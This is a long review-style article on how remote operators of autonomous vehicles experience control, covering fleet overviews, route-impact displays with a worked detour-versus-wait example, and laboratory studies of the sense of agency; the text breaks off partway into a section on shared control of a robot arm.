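# Operators' sense of control over autonomous vehicles: fleet overviews, route-impact displays and remote supervision

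## Remote operators and the feeling of being in control

A remote operator watches, helps or drives an autonomous car, shuttle or truck over a network from outside the vehicle. Operators are needed because automated driving systems still meet situations they cannot resolve, such as roadworks or a broken traffic light, and there may be nobody on board who can drive. Much of the research on remote operation deals with safety and network delay. A smaller part covers how much in control operators feel, and whether a screen that shows the rest of the fleet, or the effect of a detour on arrival time, changes that feeling and the quality of their work.

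A driverless shuttle might stop in a city street because police cars block the road. Its software detects the obstruction and requests help from a control centre. An operator who was helping another vehicle a minute earlier accepts the request, looks at video from the shuttle's cameras, and must decide whether to wait for the police to clear the street or reroute the shuttle. The wait is of unknown length, the detour might take longer or miss a stop where people are waiting, and the operator can't tell from the video which option is better. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) includes a police roadblock in a prototype tablet interface for remote operators. The operator touches "Reroute", and the screen then offers "Find Alternative Route", "Confirm" and "Cancel".

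### Watching, assisting, driving

Before the stop, somebody may have been following the shuttle's position, speed or camera images to notice when it needed help. This is remote monitoring. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) defines it strictly, as receiving data with no means of intervening. Once the operator tells the shuttle to wait or approves a detour, the work becomes remote assistance, in which the human supplies information, permission or a high-level command and the automation drives. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance, for instance to edge it past the police cars on an officer's hand signals.

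A remote operator's equipment does not reliably show whether they are driving a vehicle or assisting it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on which part of the vehicle's system receives the operator's input. Input to the software that senses the surroundings or plans a path counts as assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers, steering and brakes counts as driving. In the paper's example, an operator turns a steering wheel to show that an object ahead needs avoiding, which is assistance if the software treats the turn as information about the object. The operator might still feel like a driver.

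Monitoring is harder to classify. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of assistance and driving because, they argue, people can only watch effectively if they know what they have to detect or react to. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts watching the road as remote driving if the watcher is there to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. So two people watching identical screens could be doing different jobs, depending on what each must do when something goes wrong. The labels also matter legally. German law has provided since 2021 for a "technical supervisor" who assists driverless vehicles, but remote driving on German public roads became legal only in December 2025, under an ordinance that runs for five years.

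A remote assistance session usually ends with the operator monitoring the vehicle. In the sequence that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator confirms the final trajectory, watches the vehicle follow it and can step in if something goes wrong.

### The operator and the dispatcher

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) gathers the tasks of a control centre from the research literature and divides them between two roles. The remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time and has to grasp its situation quickly from video, vehicle data and maps. The fleet manager handles schedules, charging, disruptions and route changes, such as detours, for the whole fleet. The more common name for this second role is dispatcher, which comes from the standard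 of the engineering body SAE International. FAME's *Driverless operation dispatcher* (2025), an entry in an online taxonomy of automated mobility, repeats the SAE definition and adds that a dispatcher may perform other fleet functions.

Under this division, the dispatcher decides on detours, but Tener and Lanir's tablet gives the detour button to the person helping a single shuttle. This partly explains why an operator with one vehicle on the screen might want the dispatcher's view, since a detour affects other vehicles and other passengers.

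There are reasons to keep the jobs apart. Wolf and colleagues cite an argument that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at once, because building up an understanding of either takes too much mental effort. They allow that one person could hold both roles in a small fleet, and a dispatcher who takes over the operation of a vehicle becomes its remote operator. They are less sure about quick actions such as ordering a vehicle to a safe halt. A dispatcher would have time for that, but may not know enough about the vehicle from watching the entire fleet. The doubt matters for any display that promises the big picture: an operator can see where every shuttle is and still not know why one of them has stopped. (Working services make their own divisions; Waymo, the robotaxi company, had separate teams for dispatch, fleet response and rider support by 2021.)

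### Why control feels different from a distance

A bus driver at the same roadblock would have felt the bus slow down. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that drivers feel part of the vehicle, to the point of ducking as they pass under a low bridge. A remote operator feels no movement through the seat and no pull from the steering wheel, and any sound from the vehicle competes with the noise of the control room. Some have described the experience as driving deaf, or as like a game. Tener and Lanir tried to make up for a little of this on the screen. When the vehicle brakes, their interface shows a virtual red wall in front of it and lights the brake lights on its image. They say they did this to support the operator's feeling of control.

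The operator also joins partway through the drive. Researchers call a person "out of the loop" when automation has been doing the work and the person has lost track of what it is doing, and so cannot take over quickly. A driver who looks up from a tablet in a partly automated car has at least been sitting in it, but Mutzenich and colleagues note that a remote operator starts with no earlier exposure to the vehicle or the place. They report field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain in which operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed. When the vehicle could not identify a cause, they needed 162 seconds on average. Those vehicles were not city shuttles, and the times may not carry over, but a single piece of context was associated with a difference of more than two minutes. The roadblock is an easier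 case because Tener and Lanir assume that the vehicle can usually identify why it has stopped, and their prototype circles the police cars in red.

When an operator presses "Confirm", a machine carries out the command. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used two online experiments to study how giving such commands affects people's sense of agency. They separate the feeling of agency, an immediate and unreflective experience of having caused an event, from the judgement of agency, the considered belief afterwards that one caused it. In the second experiment, participants pressed a key, the computer spoke a direction, and a game character moved that way. Participants showed a feeling of agency over the spoken reply but none over the movement. When asked later, they mostly judged that they had caused the movement,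 provided they had been able to choose its direction. If something similar holds in a control room, an operator may feel that they caused the shuttle's acknowledgement without feeling that they caused its movement. Moving a game character with a key press is very different from directing a shuttle full of people, so this result is at most a reason to study operators directly.

### Felt control and its neighbours

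Felt control is the operator's sense of being able to influence what the vehicles do. It is easy to confuse with several other things that are also desirable in a control room.

Actual control is the operator's ability to change what the vehicles do, in time and in the intended direction. Under the German rules, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the technical supervisor proposes and may reject it if it would endanger someone. A button does not show this limit, so an operator can confidently press "Confirm" without any effect on the vehicle.

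*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 24 drivers in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had felt sufficient control. Higher ratings went with slower reactions (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers expected, and had no detectable relation to how close the car came to a collision. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a larger correction, which feels more like control. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it fits badly with the finding that drivers reacted faster in the steering mode they rated higher for control. The study shows that a rating of control cannot replace a measurement of it, though remote operators may differ from these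 drivers, who were at the wheel of a simulated car and mostly in their twenties and early thirties.

Most of this literature uses the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For the shuttle, that would mean seeing the police cars, understanding that they have closed the street, and anticipating that the side streets will soon fill up. Adding camera views does not always improve situation awareness. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, tested people on driving videos and found that their situation awareness was worse when they saw a rear view as well as the front one. Two of Tener and Lanir's participants had asked for a rear view during U-turns, and Tener and Lanir list this request among ways to increase the feeling of control. A view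 that operators want for the sake of control may therefore reduce their situation awareness, though the comparison is loose, since Mutzenich's viewers were not performing U-turns and a rear camera may be well suited to that task.

Trust, the operator's readiness to rely on the automation, did not always rise and fall with felt control in the simulator. The further a car strayed from the automation's planned path, the lower drivers rated their control and the higher they rated their trust. George and colleagues examined many such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result is only a lead for further work.

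Workload is the effort that a task demands. Tener and Lanir expect high-level commands to reduce it, because operators don't have to steer by delayed video. But one participant, a medical student who had operated unmanned ground vehicles with wheel and pedals for a year and a half, said she felt less control when she used discrete commands. This is only one person's remark, and the study's questionnaires covered usability and acceptance but not workload. It is still plausible that reducing workload weakens the sense of control, and strengthening that sense can also add workload. Mutzenich and colleagues warn that every extra piece of information on the screen takes effort to absorb, which would include a map of the fleet.

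### The claim in two links

The idea that context gives operators a sense of control comes mainly from the usability study of that tablet interface. Some of its 14 participants asked for a map, a view of the fleet and the effect of a reroute on arrival time. Operational context here means the other vehicles, waiting requests, passengers, schedules and road conditions around one vehicle's problem. A fleet overview shows the position, status and tasks of all the vehicles in an operator's charge. A route-impact display shows, before the operator confirms a reroute, how it would change the route and the arrival time. Tener and Lanir conclude that designers should increase the operator's feeling of control in every way they can.

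As advice for better supervision, this depends on two links:

- Displays of operational context raise felt control.
- Felt control improves supervision.

Whether displays raise felt control and whether felt control affects supervision are separate questions that need separate evidence. To test the first, researchers can give operators the same incidents with and without the display and ask how much control they felt. The effect of felt control on supervision is much harder to isolate. Suppose the shuttle's operator learns from a new display that the detour would add nine minutes, decides to wait, and turns out to be right. The operator also reports feeling more in control. Knowing about the nine minutes may fully explain the better decision, and researchers cannot rule this out by comparing only operators with and without the display. They would need to compare operators who have the same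 information and powers but differ in how much control they feel.

Such a study would also have to define good supervision, which includes noticing when a vehicle needs help, choosing a workable remedy in time, and leaving alone a vehicle that would have recovered without help. A stronger sense of control could do harm if it leads operators to intervene unnecessarily.

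## What fleet overviews and route-impact displays show

For years, bus and train controllers have been able to follow every vehicle on a screen. A fleet overview for autonomous vehicles uses many of the same parts: a list of vehicles, a map, a diagram of the line, a queue of requests and a set of alerts. Some published examples are products that control rooms use every day. Others are research prototypes, or patents for screens that may never have been built. Wolf and colleagues note that there is little public information about how large fleets run their control centres.

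### The vehicle list

*Interface for Mapping Remote Support to Autonomous Vehicles* (Pedersen, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2021), a patent owned by Nissan and a Florida research institute, represents each vehicle as a small icon. A square is a vehicle heading to a pick-up, and a circle is one heading to a drop-off. The icon is solid if there are passengers aboard, and a pattern inside it shows whether the vehicle is driving itself or following a person's directions. A bar shows how far the vehicle is off schedule. In one version the bar has three lengths, for deviations of under five minutes, five to fifteen minutes, and over fifteen minutes. The colour changes if there is a problem, such as a passenger's call for help, a traffic jam, a mechanical fault or a decision that needs a person.

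To show an icon like this, the control centre needs the vehicle's GPS position, current task, driving mode, occupancy and fault reports, as well as the time it should have reached its current location.

Transit agencies already use a plainer list for buses with human drivers. The *Live List View* in Swiftly's commercial product puts trips with no vehicle at the top, then the earliest vehicles, then the latest, then those on time. Early buses probably come before late ones because a bus that leaves early strands people who arrived on time. Pedersen and colleagues give example colours in which green means ahead of schedule and red means behind, which suits a taxi with one passenger better than a shuttle with a timetable.

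Motional's *Controlling the Fleet* (2024) describes a command centre in Las Vegas where a large screen at the front of the room showed the status of every active robotaxi. At a desk, a specialist could select one vehicle and check its tyre pressure, sensors and seat belts, as well as its destination and route if it had passengers.

### The map and the line diagram

*Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021) describes a research prototype from the German Aerospace Center that spreads a shuttle operator's work over seven monitors. Its map shows each shuttle as a numbered arrow that points in the direction of travel, and the operator can add layers for stops, planned paths and traffic density. Twelve professionals from public transport control centres tried a clickable mock-up and rated the usefulness of its features from 1 to 5. The display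 of the next stops on the map scored 5.00 and traffic density 3.75. But the participants had little use for the traffic layer, because none of the study's three incidents (a steering fault, a possible obstacle in front of a sensor and a suitcase in a doorway) called for a detour around traffic.

*Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes an experimental control centre whose map shows passengers waiting at bus stops as anonymous boxes, alongside the shuttle's position, speed and battery charge. The paper reports that the amount of information was hard to manage even at this small scale.

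Maps are poor at showing time. Two shuttles that look close together may be several minutes apart if there is a one-way system between them. Controllers of fixed routes therefore often have a schematic as well. The "ladder view" in Swiftly removes the geography, draws the routes side by side on the same scale, and places the vehicles along them, so that a gap or a cluster stands out. A full time-distance diagram adds a time axis: each vehicle traces a sloping line, and the line goes flat while the vehicle is stationary. (Which of these operators would rather have is a separate matter from what each can show.)

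To place a vehicle on a schematic, the software has to match the vehicle's position to a known route. A robotaxi that goes wherever its passenger asks has no such route, and a shuttle on a detour is temporarily off its route. Swiftly marks off-route vehicles in white with a red edge on its map and in its list.

### Requests and alerts

The request queue lists vehicles that have requested help. In the concept that Tener and Lanir propose, software assesses each request by urgency and vehicle type, then assigns it to the next suitable operator, possibly using physiological measurements of the operator's alertness. The operator doesn't choose which vehicle comes next. The prototype that Kettwich and colleagues tested leaves more to the operator. Operators accept incoming notifications from one table, while another shows incidents in progress and who is handling each. Three of the twelve professionals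 said the prototype lacked a ranking by priority, and they rated the importance of having one at an average of 5 out of 5.

Pedersen and colleagues propose giving each operator a lane of vehicle icons, with the most urgent vehicles higher up or larger. A fleet manager could move an icon from a busy operator's lane to someone else's. The *Teleoperations Control Center*, a simulator for experiments at the Technical University of Munich, puts a similar incident list, with priorities and assignments, next to a central map of the fleet.

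An operator can work from a queue of requests without seeing the fleet. The research interface in *Introducing ROADS* (2025) has a request list, a camera view, an information panel and an area for entering instructions. Waymo, which runs a working service, states in *Advice, not control* that its remote assistants respond to specific requests from the cars and do not continuously monitor one or more vehicles. Monitoring a fleet overview would add to that job, and Waymo might reasonably leave it to other staff.

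Alerts pick out vehicles from the live data using thresholds that someone has to set. Swiftly's *Live Operations, Map View* counts a bus as late when it is more than ten minutes behind. It counts buses as bunched when the interval between them is 75% or less of the scheduled interval, and as gapped when it is 125% or more. On a route with a bus every 12 minutes, a three-minute delay opens a 15-minute gap, which triggers the gap alert but not the lateness alert. The same screen ranks routes by their number of issues, so a route with three slightly early buses can appear above a route with one missing bus.

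Alerts can also be too vague to act on. In a field study reported in *Design Recommendations for Operation Center HMIs in Automated Fleet Operations* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025), twenty people with little experience of remote operation tried a dispatcher's screen for an automated vehicle called the CityBot. They liked the overview map and colour-coded vehicle status but wanted better handling of error messages.

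### How a display works out the effect of a detour

Published designs for route-impact displays are scarce. A US patent application, *System and Method for Providing Situational Awareness Interfaces for a Vehicle Occupant* (2023), describes a similar display for passengers. Its map shows the planned route and one or more alternatives, each with an estimated arrival time and the probability that the vehicle will need assistance on the way. The passenger can select a route for the vehicle to follow. For remote operators, Pedersen and colleagues describe a button that reroutes a vehicle around congestion, but they mention no arrival time for the new route.

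Software for bus dispatchers can tell people about a route change after it has been decided. Swiftly's *Off-Route Vehicles in Live Operations* explains how a dispatcher can draw a detour or close a stop, and the software then automatically sends the change to the tools that passengers and staff use. A route-impact display has to produce its figures before the decision, which it can do in four steps.

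The software first estimates the remaining travel time on each route. It uses the vehicle's latest position to find the distance left, then adds up predicted times for the road sections and stops ahead. Trapeze Group's transit software combines live position and progress along the route with past travel times and traffic conditions, and recalculates continuously. INIT's *Ready for take-off* describes a rival product that also uses the journey time of the previous vehicle. This works well on a regular route. On a detour there may be no previous vehicle, so the system must rely on general traffic data and its estimate is likely to be worse, though the screen may still show arrival times for both routes to the nearest minute.

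Next comes the expected waiting time. Past journeys are little help here, because the answer depends on when the police will reopen the street. The software, or a person, has to list possible durations, multiply each by its probability and add the results. The third step is a subtraction:

time saved by rerouting = (expected wait + remaining time on the normal route) − remaining time on the detour

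The final step is to work out how far each of these figures could be wrong, and to show it.

The shuttle at the roadblock can illustrate this with invented numbers. It is 10 minutes from the end of its route by the normal road and 16 minutes by the detour, so rerouting is certain to add 6 minutes. There is a 0.7 probability that the police will clear the street in 3 minutes and a 0.3 probability that they will take 20. The mean wait is therefore (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 20) = 8.1 minutes. The shuttle will arrive in 18.1 minutes on average if it waits and in 16 minutes if it reroutes. If mean arrival time is the only criterion, the operator should reroute, which saves an average of 2.1 minutes.

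### Adding the passengers

Four passengers are aboard the shuttle, and three more are waiting at a stop that the detour skips. The next vehicle will reach that stop 15 minutes after the shuttle was due. This example assumes that the next vehicle has room for all three and that nobody on the shuttle wanted to get off at that stop.

If the shuttle waits at the roadblock, the seven people lose an average of 8.1 minutes, or 56.7 passenger-minutes in total. If it reroutes, the four aboard lose 6 minutes each and the three at the stop lose 15 minutes each, for a total of 69 passenger-minutes. Waiting is now better by 12.3 passenger-minutes.

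| | Street clears in 3 minutes (probability 0.7) | Street clears in 20 minutes (probability 0.3) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's delay if it waits | 3 | 20 | 8.1 |
| Vehicle's delay if it reroutes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Passenger-minutes lost if it waits | 21 | 140 | 56.7 |
| Passenger-minutes lost if it reroutes | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The result depends heavily on the number of people at the stop. With one person, rerouting is slightly better, at 39 passenger-minutes against 40.5. With two, waiting is better, at 48.6 against 54. A display can compare the options correctly only if it has counts of both the people waiting and the people aboard, and such counts are not a standard feature. Four of the twelve professionals who tried the German Aerospace Center's prototype said it lacked information about how many passengers were in the vehicle.

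Adding up passenger-minutes also weights everyone's time equally. With rerouting, three people lose 45 of the 69 minutes, and they may be standing in the rain. An operator could reasonably give their minutes extra weight, which would strengthen the case for waiting. But if the four passengers aboard need to catch a train and have ten minutes to spare, waiting gives them a 30% chance of missing it, while rerouting gives them no chance of missing it.

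### Adding the other vehicles

The three people at the stop already depend on the next vehicle. If it follows 15 minutes behind on the same street and the police take 20 minutes, it will be stuck for 5 minutes. The three would then lose 20 minutes instead of 15, and the mean delay from rerouting would rise from 69 to 73.5 passenger-minutes. A display that treats the next vehicle's timetable as fixed would not include this added delay.

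The delay can also carry over into the shuttle's next trip. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) presents a tool for Chicago bus supervisors, who sometimes hold a bus at a stop to even out the intervals. It lists the trips due at the stop with their time to arrival, their deviation from schedule and a recommended holding time. When the supervisor selects a trip, a window shows further details, including the scheduled recovery time, which is the slack at the end of a trip before the next one begins. Operations staff had raised this as something they consider before holding a bus. (The window has a "confirm" button too, but the supervisor presses it to record that they have passed the instruction to the driver. On a remote operator's screen, the same word would send a command to the vehicle.)

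Suppose the shuttle has 10 minutes of recovery time. A 6-minute detour then has no effect on its next trip. A 20-minute wait, which has a probability of 0.3, makes the next trip start 10 minutes late, so the mean delay is 3 minutes for each passenger on that trip. With five passengers, the total for waiting rises by 15 passenger-minutes to 71.7, and rerouting, at 69, is the better choice again. This leaves out any further delay if the vehicle behind also gets stuck. The better choice has now changed twice without any change on the street. The designer has to decide how many vehicles and how much of the day the calculation should cover, and an operator who sees only the total cannot tell what the designer chose.

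### What a single arrival time hides

The wait will be either 3 or 20 minutes, so a display that shows only the mean of 8.1 minutes shows a wait that cannot happen. The 3-minute wait is more likely, and would get the shuttle to its destination 3 minutes sooner than rerouting. The 20-minute wait would get it there 14 minutes later than rerouting. A display based on the most likely wait would therefore favour waiting, while one based on the mean would favour the detour, so two operators could disagree even though their displays used the same data.

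A better display might show "probably 3 minutes, but a 3 in 10 chance of 20", though this takes longer to read than one number. Researchers have tested previews of an action's consequences in drone and rail control, but even a well-designed preview depends on accurate probabilities.

If the 0.7 comes from the control centre's records of ten similar closures, seven of which ended quickly, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. In the calculation for the seven passengers, waiting is better only if the probability of a quick clearance is above about 0.60, which is inside that interval, so the records can't settle the choice. If the true probability is 0.5, the mean wait is 11.5 minutes and waiting totals 80.5 passenger-minutes, compared with 69 for rerouting. A display that shows 0.7 without its uncertainty would then lead the operator to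 the wrong choice and make it look well supported.

The detour time is also less certain than the example assumes. If the police keep the street closed for a long time, many other drivers will take the same side streets as the shuttle, so the detour would be slowest when the wait is longest. A display that estimates the wait and the detour separately would not account for this connection.

### When the figures are out of date

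Suppose the operator decides to wait, and after four minutes the police are still there. The quick clearance has not happened, so in this example the shuttle will certainly wait another 16 minutes if it stays. The mean wait of 8.1 minutes was a reasonable estimate when the software made it, but the passing of time alone has made it wrong. If the display still shows that figure, the operator may think about half the wait is over and keep waiting, even though rerouting would still delay the shuttle by only 6 minutes.

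Old data can be hard to spot when the screen looks live. Community Transit (2021), a bus agency, introduced a public dashboard that colours routes by whether seats are available. The agency explains that the dashboard uses passenger counts from the past two weeks, but a rider might take green to mean that the bus has empty seats now. Such figures are good enough for planning a journey, but an operator who used them to decide whether the next shuttle had room for three more people could easily be wrong.

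The connection to the vehicles can also cause problems. SSATP's *Operations Control Center* advises caution about real-time data transfer between vehicles and the control centre, because communication systems differ in reliability. If the link drops, a vehicle's icon may stay at its last reported position and look exactly like that of a stationary shuttle. A time stamp beside the icon would help operators tell the two apart. Swiftly has a "Performance Unavailable" alert for a vehicle that is not keeping to its assigned work. The vehicle may have stopped moving or fallen far behind schedule, and the dispatcher still has to find out which.

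People in the control centre can introduce errors as well. Swiftly warns that if a dispatcher manually assigns a vehicle to the wrong route, the real-time predictions will be wrong even with a perfect GPS signal. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025), on operations centres for autonomous vehicles, lists data validation, availability and use as challenges.

With up-to-date figures, the operator could also do better than either button allows by waiting 3 minutes and rerouting only if the street is still closed. The shuttle would lose 3 minutes with probability 0.7 and 9 minutes with probability 0.3. Its mean delay would be 4.8 minutes, less than for rerouting at once or for waiting until the street reopens. The seven passengers would together lose an average of 39 passenger-minutes, against 56.7 and 69 for those two options. This assumes that the shuttle can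 still turn around after 3 minutes, that the detour takes no longer than before, and that the operator checks the street again. The operator may be helping another vehicle by then, so the request would have to stay in the queue with a timer on it.

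## Laboratory experiments on felt control over machines

When a shuttle turns into a side street, the operator who pressed "Confirm" may or may not feel that they made it turn. Psychologists have studied this feeling for more than twenty years, mostly with buttons, tones and simple games, and occasionally with aircraft and robot tasks closer to supervision. None of the experiments below involved a fleet of road vehicles, so they can suggest how a route-impact display or a fleet overview might affect felt control, but they can't show whether it has that effect in a control centre.

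### Matching the result to the expectation

The most widely accepted explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When a person acts, their brain predicts what they will see, hear and feel as a result, then compares that prediction with what they actually sense. If the two match, the person experiences the event as their own doing, and this experience weakens as the mismatch grows. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (2023) treats timing as central to the comparison, so an expected effect that comes too early or too late is also a mismatch.

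The account helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants moved a robotic device with the left hand and felt its touch on the right palm. The touch became more ticklish as the researchers delayed it by 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, or rotated its path by 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Participants caused the touch every time, but it matched their prediction less closely as the delay or rotation increased.

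Expecting a movement can make people feel that they control it, even when someone else makes it. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants watched themselves in a mirror while a hidden helper reached forward from behind, with the helper's hands where their own would normally appear. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement reported more control over the helper's hands. Instructions given after the movement had no such effect. Wegner argued that people infer they caused an event when they think of it just beforehand, the thought matches what happens, and there is no other obvious cause. By that reasoning, a screen that leads an operator to expect what a vehicle then does could increase felt control without adding any actual control.

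Some of the sense of control seems to arise even earlier, while the person is still deciding what to do. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews evidence that people feel more in control when they find an action easy to select. In one study, cues too brief to notice nudged participants towards the correct key or the wrong one. Participants rated their control higher after a cue towards the correct key, but only when the key press had an unexpected effect.

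### Measuring a feeling with a clock

To measure a judgement of agency, researchers can simply ask people how far they caused an event. The feeling of agency is harder to measure because the question itself makes people reflect. Researchers therefore look for a side effect of the feeling, most often intentional binding, in which people perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than a comparable interval without a voluntary action.

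In the original experiment, by the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues, participants pressed a key and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They watched a rotating clock hand and noted its position at the press or at the tone. Compared with trials that had only a press or only a tone, they placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, which shrank the perceived gap to 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the perceived gap grew to 308 milliseconds. The measure is a difference between two perceived gaps:

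binding = perceived gap without a voluntary action − perceived gap after a voluntary action

Binding here was 308 − 189 = 119 milliseconds, with the involuntary twitch as the baseline. In many later studies, people estimate the gap directly instead of using the clock.

Some of these experiments also lack a baseline. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, object that people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so an estimate that is too short counts as binding only if it is shorter than the estimate for a comparable passive event. In their own virtual-reality experiment, participants switched on a light bulb by pressing a button, had a finger pushed onto the button by the experimenter, or watched the bulb change without any press. Estimates after voluntary and forced presses did not differ, but both were shorter than estimates for the bulb alone.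 On that evidence, the shortening does not depend on intention.

Other results also give reason for caution about binding, the standard measure of the feeling of agency, and a result that rests on binding alone deserves less confidence than its p-value suggests. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) casts doubt on the idea that binding comes from the brain's predictions about movement, which is a problem for using binding to test the comparison account. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* (2014) describes a rival view in which binding is part of the perception of causes in general. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), researchers found no binding at gaps of 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds, and the reverse of binding at 400 and 600.

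Kong and colleagues, who were mainly interested in distance, conclude that current evidence doesn't show that people feel less agency over outcomes that happen farther away. This is mildly encouraging for remote operation. But the farthest light bulb was only 4.5 metres away, and a remote operator sees a distant shuttle on a screen at arm's length.

### Supervising an aircraft

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) is the founding study for machine supervision. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow a planned path until another aircraft appeared in the way. The simulator always detected the conflict, and the participant and the autopilot shared the remaining steps in four different ways.

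| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A green light and a short sound marked the moment of engagement. After 750, 1500 or 2250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated the delay. Each participant did nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

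With every step up in automation, participants perceived the same gaps as longer (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < 0.01) and gave lower ratings of their own causal role (F(3,36) = 46.20, p < 0.01). The effects were large, with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, at 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each person's estimates and ratings across the four levels. The mean correlation was −0.84, so longer perceived gaps went with weaker judgements of agency.

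At three of the four levels, the participant pressed the same button at the same point. These levels differed only in who had chosen and set the heading beforehand, and that was enough to change both measures. A remote operator who confirms a detour that software has planned is roughly in the position described in the table's third row, while one who draws the detour on a map is closer to the first.

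The correlation of −0.84 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's figure rests on four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across its levels, even if they measure different things. Participants also knew how much of the work they had done, so their ratings may simply describe the division of labour. At full automation they had no key press to time from, so they used the light and sound to estimate the interval instead. Automation also had no significant effect on the estimates at 750 milliseconds, the shortest gap, although earlier studies had found more binding at shorter gaps. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own window of delays in which binding occurs, which is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

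A larger study found a similar pattern in the ratings. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had 43 students watch a balloon inflate on a screen. Students earned money as it grew, lost it if the balloon burst, and could stop the inflation at any time. The conditions differed only in how inflation began. Students who could start it with any key at any time rated their control over the inflation at 5.12 out of 7. The rating fell to 4.58 when the computer specified the key, to 4.10 when it also specified the moment, and to 3.77 when it started the inflation itself. A small loss of control over the start lowered students' sense of control over the whole inflation, even though the stop key, which determined their earnings, worked the same way in every condition.

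### Giving a computer an instruction

In the aircraft task, the participant's command led to a single message, whereas a shuttle operator's command leads first to an acknowledgement and then to movement. Didion and colleagues set out to study this two-step sequence in two experiments, both adapted from earlier work in which one person gave instructions to another.

In the first experiment, a participant pressed a key and heard a beep. The computer then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the 120 rounds, the participant pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated that direction. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The second experiment removed the beep and replaced the square with a game character that won or lost ten points, depending on whether it moved left or right. After each round, participants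 estimated one of the time gaps between events.

| Gap | First experiment (35 people analysed) | Second experiment (47 people analysed) |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | 200–700 ms; judged short (p < 0.001) | No beep |
| Beep or key press to spoken direction | 300–700 ms; no clear error (p = 0.333) | 300–700 ms; 41.9 ms too short (p = 0.006) |
| Spoken direction to movement | 200–700 ms; judged long (p = 0.005) | 200–600 ms; 30.6 ms too long (p = 0.059) |

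Only the second experiment, therefore, found that people feel agency over the computer's reply. In the first, where a beep came between the press and the reply, the shortening applied to the beep. The simplest reading is that people feel agency over whatever happens immediately after the press. The feeling did not extend to the movement in either experiment, and whether the participant had chosen the direction made no significant difference in either (p = 0.87 and p = 0.32).

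The figures in the table are residuals, the errors left over after Didion and colleagues fitted a line to account for people's tendency to underestimate longer gaps more. In a standard fit, residuals average zero over all the data, so a negative value for one gap must be balanced by positive values elsewhere. The signs therefore show how the gaps compare with each other, and are weak evidence that participants felt agency over one event and none over another. Didion and colleagues note that the raw errors in the first experiment gave a similar pattern, which helps. But neither experiment had the passive baseline that Kong and colleagues consider essential. Also, one gap runs from a key press to a voice and the other from a voice to a moving picture, and people may time these differently for reasons unrelated to agency.

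After 18 rounds of the second experiment, participants rated their control over the movement on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings depended on having a choice. People who had pressed the space bar mostly didn't judge that they had controlled the movement, even when it won them points.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge themselves responsible when their command is specific and the outcome is meaningful. Their evidence supports the first condition. But they didn't ask for judgements in the first experiment, where the outcome was meaningless, so it is unknown whether participants would also have judged themselves responsible for the square's movement. The study also provides no evidence about bad outcomes that people chose for themselves, because participants with a choice picked the winning direction in 99% of rounds. Its findings therefore don't cover a remote operator whose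 detour goes badly.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

A remote operator usually cares more about getting the shuttle through than about how it felt, and automation that weakens agency may still do the job better. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, looked at both in a study of 24 people who steered a robot arm towards a can with a joystick. The system blended the person's command with its own:

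executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

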